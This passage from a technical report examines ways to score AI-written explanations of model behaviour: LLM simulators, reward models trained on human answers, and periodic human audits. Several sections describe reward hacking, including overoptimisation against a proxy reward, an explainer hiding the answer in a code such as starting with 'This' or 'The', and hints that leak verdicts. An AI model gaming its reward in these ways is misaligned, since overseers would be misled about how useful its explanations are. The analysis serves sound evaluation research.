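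When the explanation is a number, a formula can score it in place of readers. In another experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a model to imitate 100 biased coins and then to state each coin's probability of heads. The reward was how well the stated probability fitted the model's own simulated tosses. On coins for which the model had never seen the right answer during training, its stated probabilities came much closer to its actual behaviour. A model can't earn this reward by impressing or misleading a reader, but few explanations of a language model can take such a simple form.

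### Is a correct ranking enough?

Defenders of simulators can accept that the scores are wrong and point out that training only needs explanations to be ranked correctly. If the simulator ranks explanations in the same order as people do, it doesn't matter that the simulator gains 16 points where people gain 2.

Within a single batch, a simulator can save money even if its ranking isn't very accurate. A human score from 20 answers has a reliability of 0.17, as calculated earlier, so its correlation with true accuracy is only about 0.41 (the square root of the reliability). A simulator whose scores had the same correlation with people's true accuracy would rank the explanations about as well as 20 human answers, which cost around $12 per explanation.

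Over a training run, though, a simulator's errors don't cancel as the random errors in human answers do. Suppose that writing a description as a numbered list of conditions raises the simulator's accuracy by 3 points and lowers people's by 1. Every update will favour lists, and by the end of training all the descriptions will be lists. A simulator can therefore rank the explainer's first descriptions well and still train it to write descriptions that make people's predictions less accurate.

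Some evidence suggests that simulators' rankings are stable. Poché and colleagues used different classifiers, a different simulator and partly different datasets from the original ConSim study, but still found broadly the same methods at the top and the bottom. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both gained most from step-by-step reasoning, and gained only a little when a list of influential sentences was rewritten as more fluent prose.

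However, these comparisons are all between language models. Three of the simulators in Poché and colleagues' study agreed on about 85% of predictions, so using several of them may repeat a shared bias instead of correcting it. Much of the difference between methods' scores in ConSim also comes from the tests with hidden category names, where an explanation can score higher by leaking the names. A ranking can therefore be stable across simulators because the same leak improves all of their predictions.

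The order can differ even between two automated tests. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also measured how much explanations helped when a small model trained on them, and compared the results with GPT-5-mini's gains. The two rankings were similar for step-by-step reasoning, but their correlation was weak or negative for explanations that listed influential words or sentences. Each correlation is based on only a few combinations of model and metric, so the exact values mean little.

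Hong and Roth's results allow a rough comparison between GPT-4.1 and people, but across types of question instead of explanations. The volunteers gained most, 6 points, on questions that came with extra background facts. GPT-4.1 gained least on those, between 1 and 2 points, because it already predicted them well without explanations. There were at most 100 questions of each type, so the order of the volunteers' gains could easily be due to chance.

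None of these 2026 studies had people and simulators rank the same competing explanations, which is the evidence needed for the defence. An experimenter could collect it before training by giving 100 descriptions to both. Collecting 20 human answers per description, or 2,000 in total, would cost about $1,240 at 62 cents per independent answer. Noise in the human scores would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to a measured correlation of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.1. Using 400 descriptions would halve the standard error and cost about $5,000. Even a good result would apply only to the descriptions the explainer writes before training, and training on the simulator's score will change them.

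## Reward models trained on human answers

One way to avoid an LLM simulator's biases is to record real human answers and train a model to predict them. Given an explanation and an item, this human-response model outputs the probability that a subject will give each possible answer.

In the chatbot example, the experimenter would collect people's predictions for several thousand combinations of description and request, and train the response model to reproduce them. When the explainer writes a new description, the response model estimates how often people who read it would predict the chatbot's responses correctly. The experimenter can get the real responses by running the chatbot, so scoring the description takes no further human work.

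### How HD-RL works

Shu and colleagues trained their explainer in this way and call the method HD-RL. Their subjects used short hints to judge whether a person or an AI system had written a post. Half of the 4,520 posts came from Reddit before the release of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other half from summaries of those posts. The researchers used 60% of the posts to collect human decisions, 25% to train the explainer and 15% for the final test. They kept each human post in the same part as its AI rewrite, so neither the explainer nor the response model trained on the counterpart of a test post.

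For each post in the first part, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a set of hints in the form "Look for...". The researchers kept the two least similar sets, which gave 5,424 pairs of a post and a set of hints. A total of 2,452 unpaid volunteers made the 21,263 decisions, about 3.9 per pair, and were right 51.3% of the time.

The response model uses Qwen 3.6, a language model with 27 billion parameters, to convert a post and its hints into 5,120 numbers that represent their content. Five small neural networks each turn these numbers into a probability that a reader will answer "AI", and the response model averages the five probabilities. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The researchers trained these networks but left Qwen unchanged, because a full language model could easily have memorised 21,263 decisions instead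 of learning from them.

If *q* is the predicted probability that a reader answers correctly, the reward is

reward = max(1 + log *q*, −5).

Because of the logarithm, misleading hints reduce the reward especially sharply. Raising *q* from 60% to 65% adds 0.08 to the reward, while raising it from 10% to 15% adds 0.41. The floor of −5 limits the influence of extreme predictions.

This reward can favour caution over accuracy. Suppose the explainer is 60% sure that a post is AI-written. A strong hint would lead 90% of readers to the right answer if the explainer is right and 10% if it is wrong, for an average of 58%. A neutral hint would lead 50% of readers to the right answer. The strong hint produces better decisions, but its average reward is 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the neutral hint. GRPO probably reduces this effect because it rescales rewards within each group. Shu and colleagues say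 that future work should compare the logarithmic reward with one based directly on predicted accuracy.

The explainer, also a copy of Qwen 3.6, was trained with GRPO on groups of eight sets of hints. Two penalties discouraged long hints and large departures from the original Qwen's way of writing.

The response model scored all of the roughly 27,000 sets of hints in the training run. At 3.9 human answers per set, the run would have needed about 106,000 answers, which would have taken 20 months to collect at the volunteers' pace. At the crowdworker prices calculated earlier (24 to 62 cents per answer), they would have cost $26,000 to $66,000, compared with $5,000 to $13,000 for the 21,263 decisions. The saving grows if the researchers repeat the run with different settings, because they can reuse the response model.

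### Results of the randomized test

The final test compared four explainers trained from Qwen 3.6 with different rewards. The first used HD-RL, and the second repeated HD-RL with 21,263 synthetic decisions that Qwen made while posing as a human reader. The third was rewarded for giving the correct verdict on the post after writing its hints. The fourth trained on an AI judge's preferences.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 693 participants to one explainer. The table gives estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between people and posts, with 95% confidence intervals. The overall interval for the explainer that trained on its own verdicts is approximate, calculated from the intervals for the two kinds of post.

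| Source of the reward | Overall | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% (60.4–66.8) | 66.6% (62.8–70.1) | 60.7% (56.6–64.6) |
| Synthetic decisions | 55.1% (50.9–59.2) | 61.8% (57.0–66.4) | 48.2% (43.3–53.1) |
| Explainer's own verdicts | 54.6% (about 50–59) | 61.0% (55.8–65.9) | 48.1% (42.7–53.6) |
| AI judge's preferences | 51.0% (47.5–54.5) | 57.6% (53.5–61.7) | 44.3% (40.1–48.5) |

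The comparison with synthetic decisions is the most informative, because only the source of the answers differs. Human answers gave an advantage of 8.6 points (interval roughly 3 to 14, p = 0.001). Qwen was right in 76.4% of its synthetic decisions, far more often than the volunteers. A response model trained on those decisions learns which hints suit a reader who, unlike most people, can already recognise AI writing.

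The groups were uneven, with 230 people for HD-RL, 136 for synthetic decisions, 208 for the AI judge and 119 for the explainer's own verdicts. If people had been equally likely to join each group, numbers this uneven would occur less than once in a million experiments. Either people were more likely to join some groups, which would be harmless, or they were more likely to leave some groups before answering anything, which could bias the comparison. The test also included only one trained explainer per method, so the intervals don't account for random variation between training runs.

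### What HD-RL does not establish

None of the four groups judged posts without hints or saw hints from the untrained Qwen, so we don't know how much HD-RL's explanations helped. The volunteers' 51.3% in the first phase is a poor baseline because they saw different posts, with hints from other models. They were right on only 41.2% of AI-written posts, so those hints may have misled them, or people may tend to answer "human". A group without hints would have distinguished these possibilities.

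The task also differs from a prediction test because an explainer that can recognise AI writing can earn a high reward by choosing words that suggest the right verdict. The hints never gave a verdict, but their wording often implied one. In the first phase, volunteers were right on 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints pointed to features typical of AI, and on 37.3% when they pointed to features typical of people. In one published example, HD-RL's hints for an AI-written post include "balanced", "calibrated", "smooth" and "structured", which are all on the researchers' own list of words that suggest AI authorship.

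That is acceptable if the purpose is to help people judge posts, but in a prediction test it would be answer leakage. The response model would learn that people follow an implied answer, and the explainer would learn to imply it. The human test must not leak answers in this way before anyone trains a response model on its results.

Shu and colleagues also present their response model as nearly perfect. It predicted 71.0% of decisions correctly on posts it hadn't seen, and they calculate that no model could exceed 72.9% on their data. They got this ceiling by finding the most common answer for each pair and counting how often individual answers matched it. Using the same answers for both steps can make the ceiling too high. If four people tossed coins for each pair, this method would give a ceiling of about 69%, even though nobody can expect to predict more than half of coin tosses correctly.

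The Brier score makes it possible to correct for this. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual answer, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The researchers report a minimum of 0.17 from the same calculation. With 3.9 answers per pair, this is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/3.9, so the best possible score on new answers is about 0.23. If so, even a perfect model could predict only about 65% of individual answers, or 67% if the reported 0.17 was rounded up from 0.165.

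The reported results of 71.0% and 0.18 are better than these limits, so something in the evaluation needs explaining. The researchers may have scored the model against the most common answer for each pair, which is easier to predict than one person's answer. If people split 65 to 35 on a typical pair, a model that always picks the more likely answer matches the majority of four people about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. The randomized test doesn't depend on these figures, but someone planning a similar project shouldn't expect to predict 71% of individual answers.

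More reassuringly, a response model that saw only the posts predicted 60.8% of decisions correctly, barely better than the roughly 60% it would get by always predicting "human". Most of the full response model's accuracy therefore came from the hints, which is necessary for it to rank different hints for the same post.

It is less clear whether a response model could learn the small differences typical of prediction tests. With 21,263 independent answers, a simple comparison has 80% power to detect an accuracy change of about 2 points if the feature causing it appears in half the explanations, or about 9 points if it appears in only 1% of them. The implied verdicts changed accuracy by 28 points, so HD-RL had a much easier pattern to learn.

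### Predicting human scores for vision models

The closest work to an automated prediction test for a model's internals is in image recognition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected human answers partly so that others could develop such a test. They reused Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people choose which of two new images activates a unit of the network more. About 30 people did the task for each of 767 units from nine models. Mechanical Turk workers gave more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

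People were right about 80% of the time when shown natural images as examples. The researchers estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014, would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They tried to predict the human scores from simple properties of a unit, such as how concentrated its activity was within an image, but found no reliable relationship.

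A later method does predict them. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) use DreamSim, a program that measures how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new images, they calculate its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. They take a larger result for the correct image as evidence that people would choose it. A formula with one adjustable parameter converts the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of images.

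This score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. In a simulation of the noise from having only 30 answers per unit, even a perfect score reached only about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick the units that should be easiest and hardest in two networks, then tested these on 236 people. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the human results.

The researchers used only 5% of the units to set the score's one parameter, mainly to bring the scores into the same range as human accuracy. They needed very few human answers to build the score because DreamSim had already learned from people's judgments of similarity, and the task mostly requires comparing how images look. The human dataset was more important for checking the result. Written descriptions have no obvious equivalent of DreamSim, since two descriptions can look almost identical and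 lead people to opposite predictions.

The score has three limits as a training reward. It predicts which units are easy to understand from one type of explanation, but a reward has to compare different explanations of the same thing. The test images were unusually easy. In the 2023 experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers chose slightly less extreme images, and the units that had been easiest were not necessarily still the easiest. Zimmermann and colleagues have also not trained a network to raise the score. When they trained a network normally for 100 passes through the data, its average score peaked after the first pass and then fell as the network got better at classifying images. They suspect that the early units detect simple features such as colours, so a network rewarded for this score might keep those units and classify images less well.

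### Simulated subjects trained on the correct answers

A model can also learn the prediction task without any human answers. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a separate model, called a SimEval, for each type of explanation. For a forward simulation test, the SimEval receives many inputs with their explanations and learns to predict the target model's outputs. Its accuracy on new inputs shows how much useful information the explanations contain. Unlike an LLM simulator, which only follows instructions, a SimEval trains on examples of the task.

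The researchers tried this on forward simulation, counterfactual questions and finding errors in training data. When a SimEval did significantly better with one type of explanation than with another, people did too. The check for forward simulation is weak because it compared their results with Hase and Bansal's experiment, which was too small to establish which methods helped.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend SimEvals to help choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests. They warn that small differences between SimEvals results may not appear in tests on people and that the method leaves out cognitive biases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) agrees that such biases make it unrealistic to replace human tests for now.

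SimEvals would be risky as a training reward because they learn any pattern that reveals the answer. For example, an explainer might begin its explanation with "This" when the chatbot will decline and "The" when it will comply. People wouldn't notice, but a SimEval would soon predict every response correctly, and the explainer would get the maximum reward for a code that no human reader understands. A human-response model is less vulnerable because it learns from the answers of people who would also miss the code.

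### When the proxy rises and the true score falls

A human-response model can rank an explainer's early explanations well and still fail later in training, as the explainer gradually learns to produce explanations that score higher than they should. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this problem, called overoptimisation, in chatbot responses. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model to supply the "true" scores and trained smaller reward models on its judgments as proxies. As they selected or trained for higher proxy scores, the true score first rose and then fell.

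They measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every text the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. With *d* as its square root, the true gain from choosing the output with the highest proxy score was close to

true gain = *d* × (α − β*d*).

Here α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Suppose that for the chatbot descriptions α is 8 points and β is 2. Choosing the best of about 6 descriptions then improves people's accuracy by 6 points, and choosing the best of about 150 improves it by 8. Choosing the best of 22,000 improves it by only 6, although that description has the highest proxy score. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log *d* in place of the second *d*, but the curve also rises and then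 falls.

This fall in the true score requires some error other than normally distributed random noise, such as the proxy overvaluing a feature that becomes more common as training continues. With only random noise of that kind, the expected true gain would be the proxy gain times the proxy's reliability, as with noisy human scores, so a higher proxy score would still mean a higher true score on average.

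Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A human-response model will probably need many more than 2,000 answers, because the comparisons in their experiment contained no noise.

More data helps surprisingly slowly after that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show for a simplified case that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as

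√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Leaving out the constants, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the achievable gain by only 11%. The formula also implies that *K* should grow in step with log *M*. A larger *K* risks overoptimisation, and a smaller one leaves possible improvement unused.

The researchers tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and found a close fit, even when about a third of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. For their smallest proxy, a formula with log *M* and no square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. They again used another reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing outputs instead of training a model. But if human answers behave similarly, paying for ten times as many answers about the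 explainer's first descriptions would be poor value. The money would probably be better spent on answers about the descriptions that training produces later.

HD-RL's explainer did best in the final test, so it was not overoptimised enough to make people do badly. But the test included only the finished version, so we can't tell whether people would have done better with an earlier one.

### Warning signs

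Disagreement between the networks in a response model is one sign that its score may be wrong. All of them are trained to fit the human answers, so their scores tend to be similar for explanations like those in the data and may differ for unfamiliar ones. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), small reward networks on top of a single unchanged language model gave different scores to the same outputs even though their training was identical. HD-RL has nearly the same structure, so comparing the scores from its five networks could help detect unreliable rewards with almost no extra computation.

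An experimenter can also make the reward depend on how much the networks disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine their predictions: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five networks predict accuracies of 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72% for one description, and 55%, 60%, 80%, 85% and 90% for another. The second description gets the higher reward if the average is used, 74% to 70%, but the first does if the lowest prediction is used, 68% to 55%. The first also gets the higher reward if the variance is subtracted with a multiple above about 2, with accuracies written as proportions. HD-RL uses the plain average, so its reward doesn't account for disagreement between the networks.

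Agreement is much weaker evidence that a score is right. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), combining several reward models can reduce overoptimisation but not eliminate it, because the models share some errors. The paper cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which the models' uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors, partly because they all came from the same language model. HD-RL's five networks also share Qwen features and human answers, so if those features miss something that confuses people, all five will be wrong. Response models built on different language models should give better warning of errors, though they can still make the same mistakes.

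The other sign is distance from the explanations that people answered questions about. HD-RL penalises departures from the original Qwen, but the volunteers saw hints from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. Its explainer's output could therefore differ from the human data at the start of training without being penalised. Collecting the first human answers on the untrained explainer's own explanations would avoid this mismatch. During training, the experimenter could use Qwen's 5,120 numbers to measure how far each new explanation is from the most similar one in the human data. Simpler measures, such as average length or the share of explanations containing a particular phrase, can also reveal a sudden change.

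Limiting how far a model can move from its starting point doesn't guarantee that it won't exploit the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training earlier and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting point. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits can also keep a model from improving as much as it otherwise could. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case in which more conservative initial training, meant to keep a model close to its starting point, made it exploit the reward more when training continued.

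An explainer can also go wrong without triggering either warning. Suppose the people who saw the few nine-condition descriptions in the original data happened to get easy requests. All five networks would learn that long descriptions help, so they would disagree little, and new long descriptions would lie close to the old ones. The proxy reward would rise as the descriptions grew longer, even if people were getting worse at predicting the chatbot.

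## Occasional human audits of a cheap reward

New human answers may be the only way to find out that a proxy reward is rising while people get worse at predicting the target model. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) describes an early case from text summarization. Developers tuned their systems to ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, until the systems scored as well as human writers, but human judges saw hardly any improvement.

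An audit looks for this problem by testing the current explainer's descriptions on people.

### The procedure

For the chatbot descriptions, an audit could run as follows:

1. Freeze a checkpoint and draw about 60 of its descriptions at random, keeping any that look odd.
2. Choose new requests for subjects to predict, and record the gain that the proxy predicts for these descriptions and requests.
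3. Decide what result will stop training.
4. Randomly assign new subjects to read a description from this checkpoint, a description from the previously audited checkpoint, or no description. All three groups predict responses to the same requests.
5. Compare the measured gain with the proxy's prediction and with the previous checkpoint's gain.

The experimenter should choose the stopping rule before seeing any answers, because it is easy to find excuses for a bad result after paying for a long training run.

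Suppose the proxy predicts a gain of 9 points, but the true gain is 2. The formula for two separate groups gives the number of answers needed, with the 7-point gap in place of the gain. A one-sided test is enough because only a shortfall matters, so 1.645 replaces 1.96. For 80% power, each arm needs

(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.2356) / 0.07² ≈ 600 answers.

The table shows how this number grows as the proxy's prediction gets closer to the true gain of 2 points. The costs cover the control arm and the current checkpoint, at 62 cents per independent answer.

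| Gain the proxy predicts | Gap | Answers per arm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 7 points | 600 | $740 |
| 7 points | 5 points | 1,180 | $1,460 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 3,270 | $4,050 |
| 4 points | 2 points | 7,350 | $9,110 |

These counts assume independent answers. If each subject answers 20 items, the design effect is 1.95, so 600 independent answers per arm become about 1,170 answers from 59 subjects. The costs already include this increase.

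Confirming that the 2-point gain is above zero would take about 7,350 answers per arm, 12 times as many as detecting the 7-point gap. A small audit can therefore show that the proxy overstates the gain, but not whether the descriptions help at all.

With 600 answers per arm, the measured gain has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The rule is to stop if the measured gain is below about 4.4 points, which is 1.645 standard errors below the predicted gain of 9. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the proxy is right. An explainer with a true gain of 5 points, just over half the predicted gain, would still pass about 59% of the time.

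LLM simulators need a different rule, because they tend to overestimate gains even when they rank explanations well. If an early audit found a gain of 3 points where the simulator predicted 6, the ratio is one half, and a later prediction of 12 should count as 6. A single audit gives only a rough estimate of this ratio, so it is better to update the estimate after each audit.

### How often to audit

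With all three arms, an audit of this size costs about $1,100. Ten would cost $11,000, compared with nearly $600,000 for the run in which people scored every explanation. The experimenter could afford to audit often, but audits close together add little. If the proxy's predicted gain has risen from 6 to 8 points since the last audit, 600 answers per arm are too few to tell whether the human gain also rose by 2 points or stayed the same.

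Auditing makes more sense after a substantial change in the proxy score or in the explainer's distance from the original model. In the overoptimisation experiments described earlier, the true score varied smoothly with that distance, so distance is a better guide to when to audit than the number of updates.

Several small audits together can show a trend that no single audit could. Suppose six audits take place when the proxy predicts gains of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 points. The slope of a line fitted to the results estimates how much the human gain rises for each point of predicted gain, with a standard error of about 0.34. The slope should be 1 if the proxy is right and 0 if the later improvements are illusory, a difference of about three standard errors.

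The control arm can be smaller in later audits, because the chatbot and the type of request stay the same during training. The experimenter can pool control answers from all the audits and add a few new ones each time to check whether the panel of subjects has changed.

When training is as cheap as it was for Pres and colleagues, it may be best to finish the run and then audit several saved checkpoints together. Little is lost by discovering a problem afterwards, and the checkpoints can share one control arm and one set of requests. Auditing during the run is more useful when computing time is expensive or when the answers will help retrain the proxy.

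Frequent audits also cause false alarms. If each audit has a 5% chance of stopping training when the proxy is right, ten audits have a 40% chance of stopping it at least once. Lowering the risk to 0.5% per audit raises the number of answers needed per arm from 600 to about 1,130. A cheaper solution is to repeat the audit with new subjects after a first alarm, and to stop training only if the second result is also bad.

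### Ending an audit early

If the descriptions are very bad, the first few hundred answers may already show it. But applying the ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches raises the risk of a false alarm to about 13%. Sequential tests avoid this with stricter limits. Chaganty and colleagues suggest a type of rule that stops collecting answers once the confidence interval is narrow enough.

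Another type, the sequential probability ratio test, is for choosing between two specific possibilities. After each batch, the experimenter calculates how many times more probable the results would be if the true gain were 2 points than if it were 9. To keep a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the problem, the experimenter stops training when this ratio reaches 16 (0.80/0.05) and lets training continue when it falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95).

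This test needs an average of about 370 answers per arm if the true gain is 2 points and 260 if it is 9, compared with 600 for the fixed test. Some audits will need more than 600, so the budget should leave room for extra answers. Each batch should consist of complete sessions, and the calculation has to account for the design effect.

### Adding proxy scores to the human estimate

A proxy can score thousands of descriptions for almost nothing, and these scores can make the human estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small set of real measurements with many predictions without assuming that the predictions are accurate. For an average, the estimate is

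average proxy score on many descriptions + average of (human score − proxy score) on the audited descriptions.

Suppose the proxy predicts 71% accuracy on average for 10,000 descriptions. For the audited ones, it predicts 72%, but people are right only 64% of the time. The average difference is −8 points, so the estimate of human accuracy across all the descriptions is 71 − 8 = 63%. This is one point below the audit result because the audited descriptions scored one point above average on the proxy, which suggests they were slightly better than usual. If the proxy is 8 points too high everywhere, the error cancels because it raises both the 71% and the 72% subtracted from the human result.

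A poor proxy would add noise to this estimate. *PPI++* (2023) deals with that by multiplying the proxy scores by a weight λ. If *Y* is a human score and *f* is the proxy's score for it, the variance of each corrected score *Y* − λ*f* is

Var(*Y*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, *f*) + λ² Var(*f*).

This is smallest when λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*)/Var(*f*), where it equals

(1 − *r*²) × Var(*Y*).

Here *r* is the correlation between the human and proxy scores. If the proxy is useless, *r* and λ are both zero, and the estimate is the average of the human scores. *PPI++* reports that tuning the weight is "essentially never worse" than using the human data alone or giving the predictions full weight.

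In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) turned this result into sample-size formulas. The number of human answers needed falls by a fraction of about *r*², so a correlation of 0.71 halves it and one of 0.95 cuts it by 90%. These figures assume that the proxy scores far more descriptions than people do. With *n* human answers and *N* additional proxy scores, the reduction is *r*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*).

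### Why the saving is small

In a prediction test, *r* is low even for an excellent proxy, because a subject with a 65% probability of being right scores either 1 or 0, and a proxy can at best predict the probability. If true accuracy varies between descriptions and requests with a standard deviation of 14 points, the predictable part of the variance is 0.14²/0.24, or about 8%. A perfect proxy would then have an *r* of 0.29 and would reduce the 600 answers per arm to about 550, saving around $60. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the saving is about 1%.

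Chaganty and colleagues faced the same problem in evaluating computer-written text. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions and combined them with automatic scores such as ROUGE. Their method uses the automatic score as a control variate and is essentially the same as prediction-powered inference. It reduced the number of human judgments needed by 7% to 13%.

They explain the result by separating two sources of variation in human judgments. One is the real difference in quality between texts, and the other is the noise in people's judgments of the same text. If γ is the noise variance divided by the quality variance, and ρ is the correlation between the automatic score and the average human judgment, the number of judgments falls by a factor of

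(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ).

For most of their questions, γ was between 0.6 and 1.2. An automatic score that perfectly matched the average human judgment would have reduced the number of judgments needed by a factor of 2.4 to 7.3. With the existing automatic scores and no noise in the human judgments, the factor would have been 1.4 to 1.7. In the running case, with a standard deviation of 14 points, γ is about 11, so a perfect proxy gives a factor of only 1.09.

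Reducing noise in the human measurement therefore helps more than improving the proxy. Chaganty and colleagues lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36 by asking people to correct a summary instead of rating its overall quality, though each correction cost about 40 cents and each rating about 15 cents. For a prediction test, the experimenter could ask subjects how likely the chatbot is to comply and score the probability they give to its actual response. This might remove some of the randomness from answers subjects are unsure about. But the score would also depend on how well subjects judge their own uncertainty, so it would measure something slightly different from accuracy.

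### Results from AI evaluation

Language models now supply many of the cheap scores in AI evaluation, but the savings remain modest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a language model judging another model agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model is right, using the judge's scores can at best halve the number of true labels needed. In the paper's experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving stayed below this limit except when strong judges evaluated a much weaker model. The earlier applications it reviews rarely did better than having 50% more human labels.

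Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement with people doesn't guarantee any saving. In the running case, a proxy that always predicts the subject will be right agrees with 60% of the control answers but has no correlation with them.

In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same chatbot response as people in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. If each of the two choices was correct about half the time, this corresponds to an *r* of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%. The paper also describes a classifier trained to find the comparisons where GPT-5.2 is likely to agree with people, so that the estimate can use GPT-5.2's labels only for those.

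| Proxy | Correlation | Human answers saved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, accuracy varies by 5 points | 0.10 | 1% |
| Perfect, accuracy varies by 14 points | 0.29 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 predicting human preferences | 0.37 | 13% |
| Needed to halve the number of answers | 0.71 | 50% |

Shu and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.18 for their response model, which would imply a saving of 28%, but the more realistic limit of 0.23 calculated earlier allows only about 10%. LLM simulators may save even less. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes were almost unrelated to the volunteers', so the correlation between its scores and theirs would have been close to zero.

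Correcting a proxy score's bias is more valuable than reducing the number of human scores needed. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using 20 to 200 human-scored texts and 800 texts that had only automatic scores. When an automatic score from a language model was used alone, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. Averaging 10,000 proxy scores without the human correction would likewise give a precise but possibly wrong result.

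Gao, Sicilia and Shi also found that the standard significance test can give too many false positives when there are few human scores. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the score differences many times to estimate how large the average difference would be by chance alone.

They point out that an automatic score with a negative correlation saves as many human answers as one with an equally strong positive correlation, because the formula squares *r*. This is convenient for an audit, but using such a score as a reward would train the explainer in the wrong direction. The experimenter should therefore check the sign of the correlation as well as how many human answers the score saves.

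### Random or targeted samples

A random sample of descriptions gives an unbiased estimate of the average gain, but it may contain very few of the descriptions most likely to be bad. Suppose the networks in a human-response model make very different predictions for 10% of the descriptions. People are right 50% of the time after reading these descriptions and 64% of the time after reading the others, so the overall average is 62.6%. In a random sample of 600 answers, only about 60 concern the descriptions in that 10%, and their average has a standard error of 6.5 points.

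If the experimenter collects half of the 600 answers on doubtful descriptions, the standard error for that group falls to 2.9 points. The plain average over all 600 answers is then 57%, which is too low. Weighting the two groups by their true shares corrects it: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 64% = 62.6%. But the standard error of the weighted average rises from 2.0 to 2.5 points, as if the sample had only about 370 answers.

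Targeting works only for problems the experimenter already suspects, and this sample would miss any mistake that all the networks share. Keeping at least half of the audit random therefore seems sensible.

The weights are easy to calculate if the experimenter fixes the sampling plan in advance, but harder if early answers determine which descriptions to test next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier human answers, though recent extensions relax this assumption. A sequential audit with random sampling avoids this complication because earlier answers affect when the audit ends but not which descriptions are tested.

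### Retraining on the answers

Audit answers are good training data for a human-response model because they come from people reading descriptions written by the explainer's current checkpoint. With 59 subjects answering 20 items each, every audit adds about 1,170 answers. Ten audits would add about 11,700, more than half as many as Shu and colleagues collected in four months.

The experimenter has to finish the audit before retraining the response model on the audit's answers. A model trained on those answers will fit them too well, so the average difference between human and predicted scores will be close to zero even if the model is badly wrong about new descriptions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the general rule that the correction is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used to correct them.

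Permanently setting aside some answers would satisfy this rule but waste training data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses every answer for both training and measuring error. For an audit, the experimenter could divide the answers into five parts, train five response models on four parts each, and measure each model's error on the part left out of its training. Zrnic and Candès's method gave more precise results than setting data aside, and its confidence intervals varied less. All answers from one subject, and all answers about one description, should stay in the same part. Otherwise a model could appear accurate just because it had learned from the same person or text.

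Retraining also changes the scale of the proxy reward. A description that scored 9 points under the old response model might score 4 under the new one, so a fall in the reward after retraining doesn't mean the explainer got worse. Rescoring the descriptions from earlier checkpoints with the new model makes the results comparable.

### What to do after a failed audit

A failed audit shows that people gain less than the proxy predicts, but not how the explainer should change any particular description. Twenty answers per description are too few to identify bad descriptions reliably, but the audit can compare large groups of them. If half of the 60 descriptions are long and half are short, the audit has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points between the two groups. If it finds one, the experimenter could return to the last checkpoint that passed, correct the proxy's bias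 toward long descriptions and resume training.

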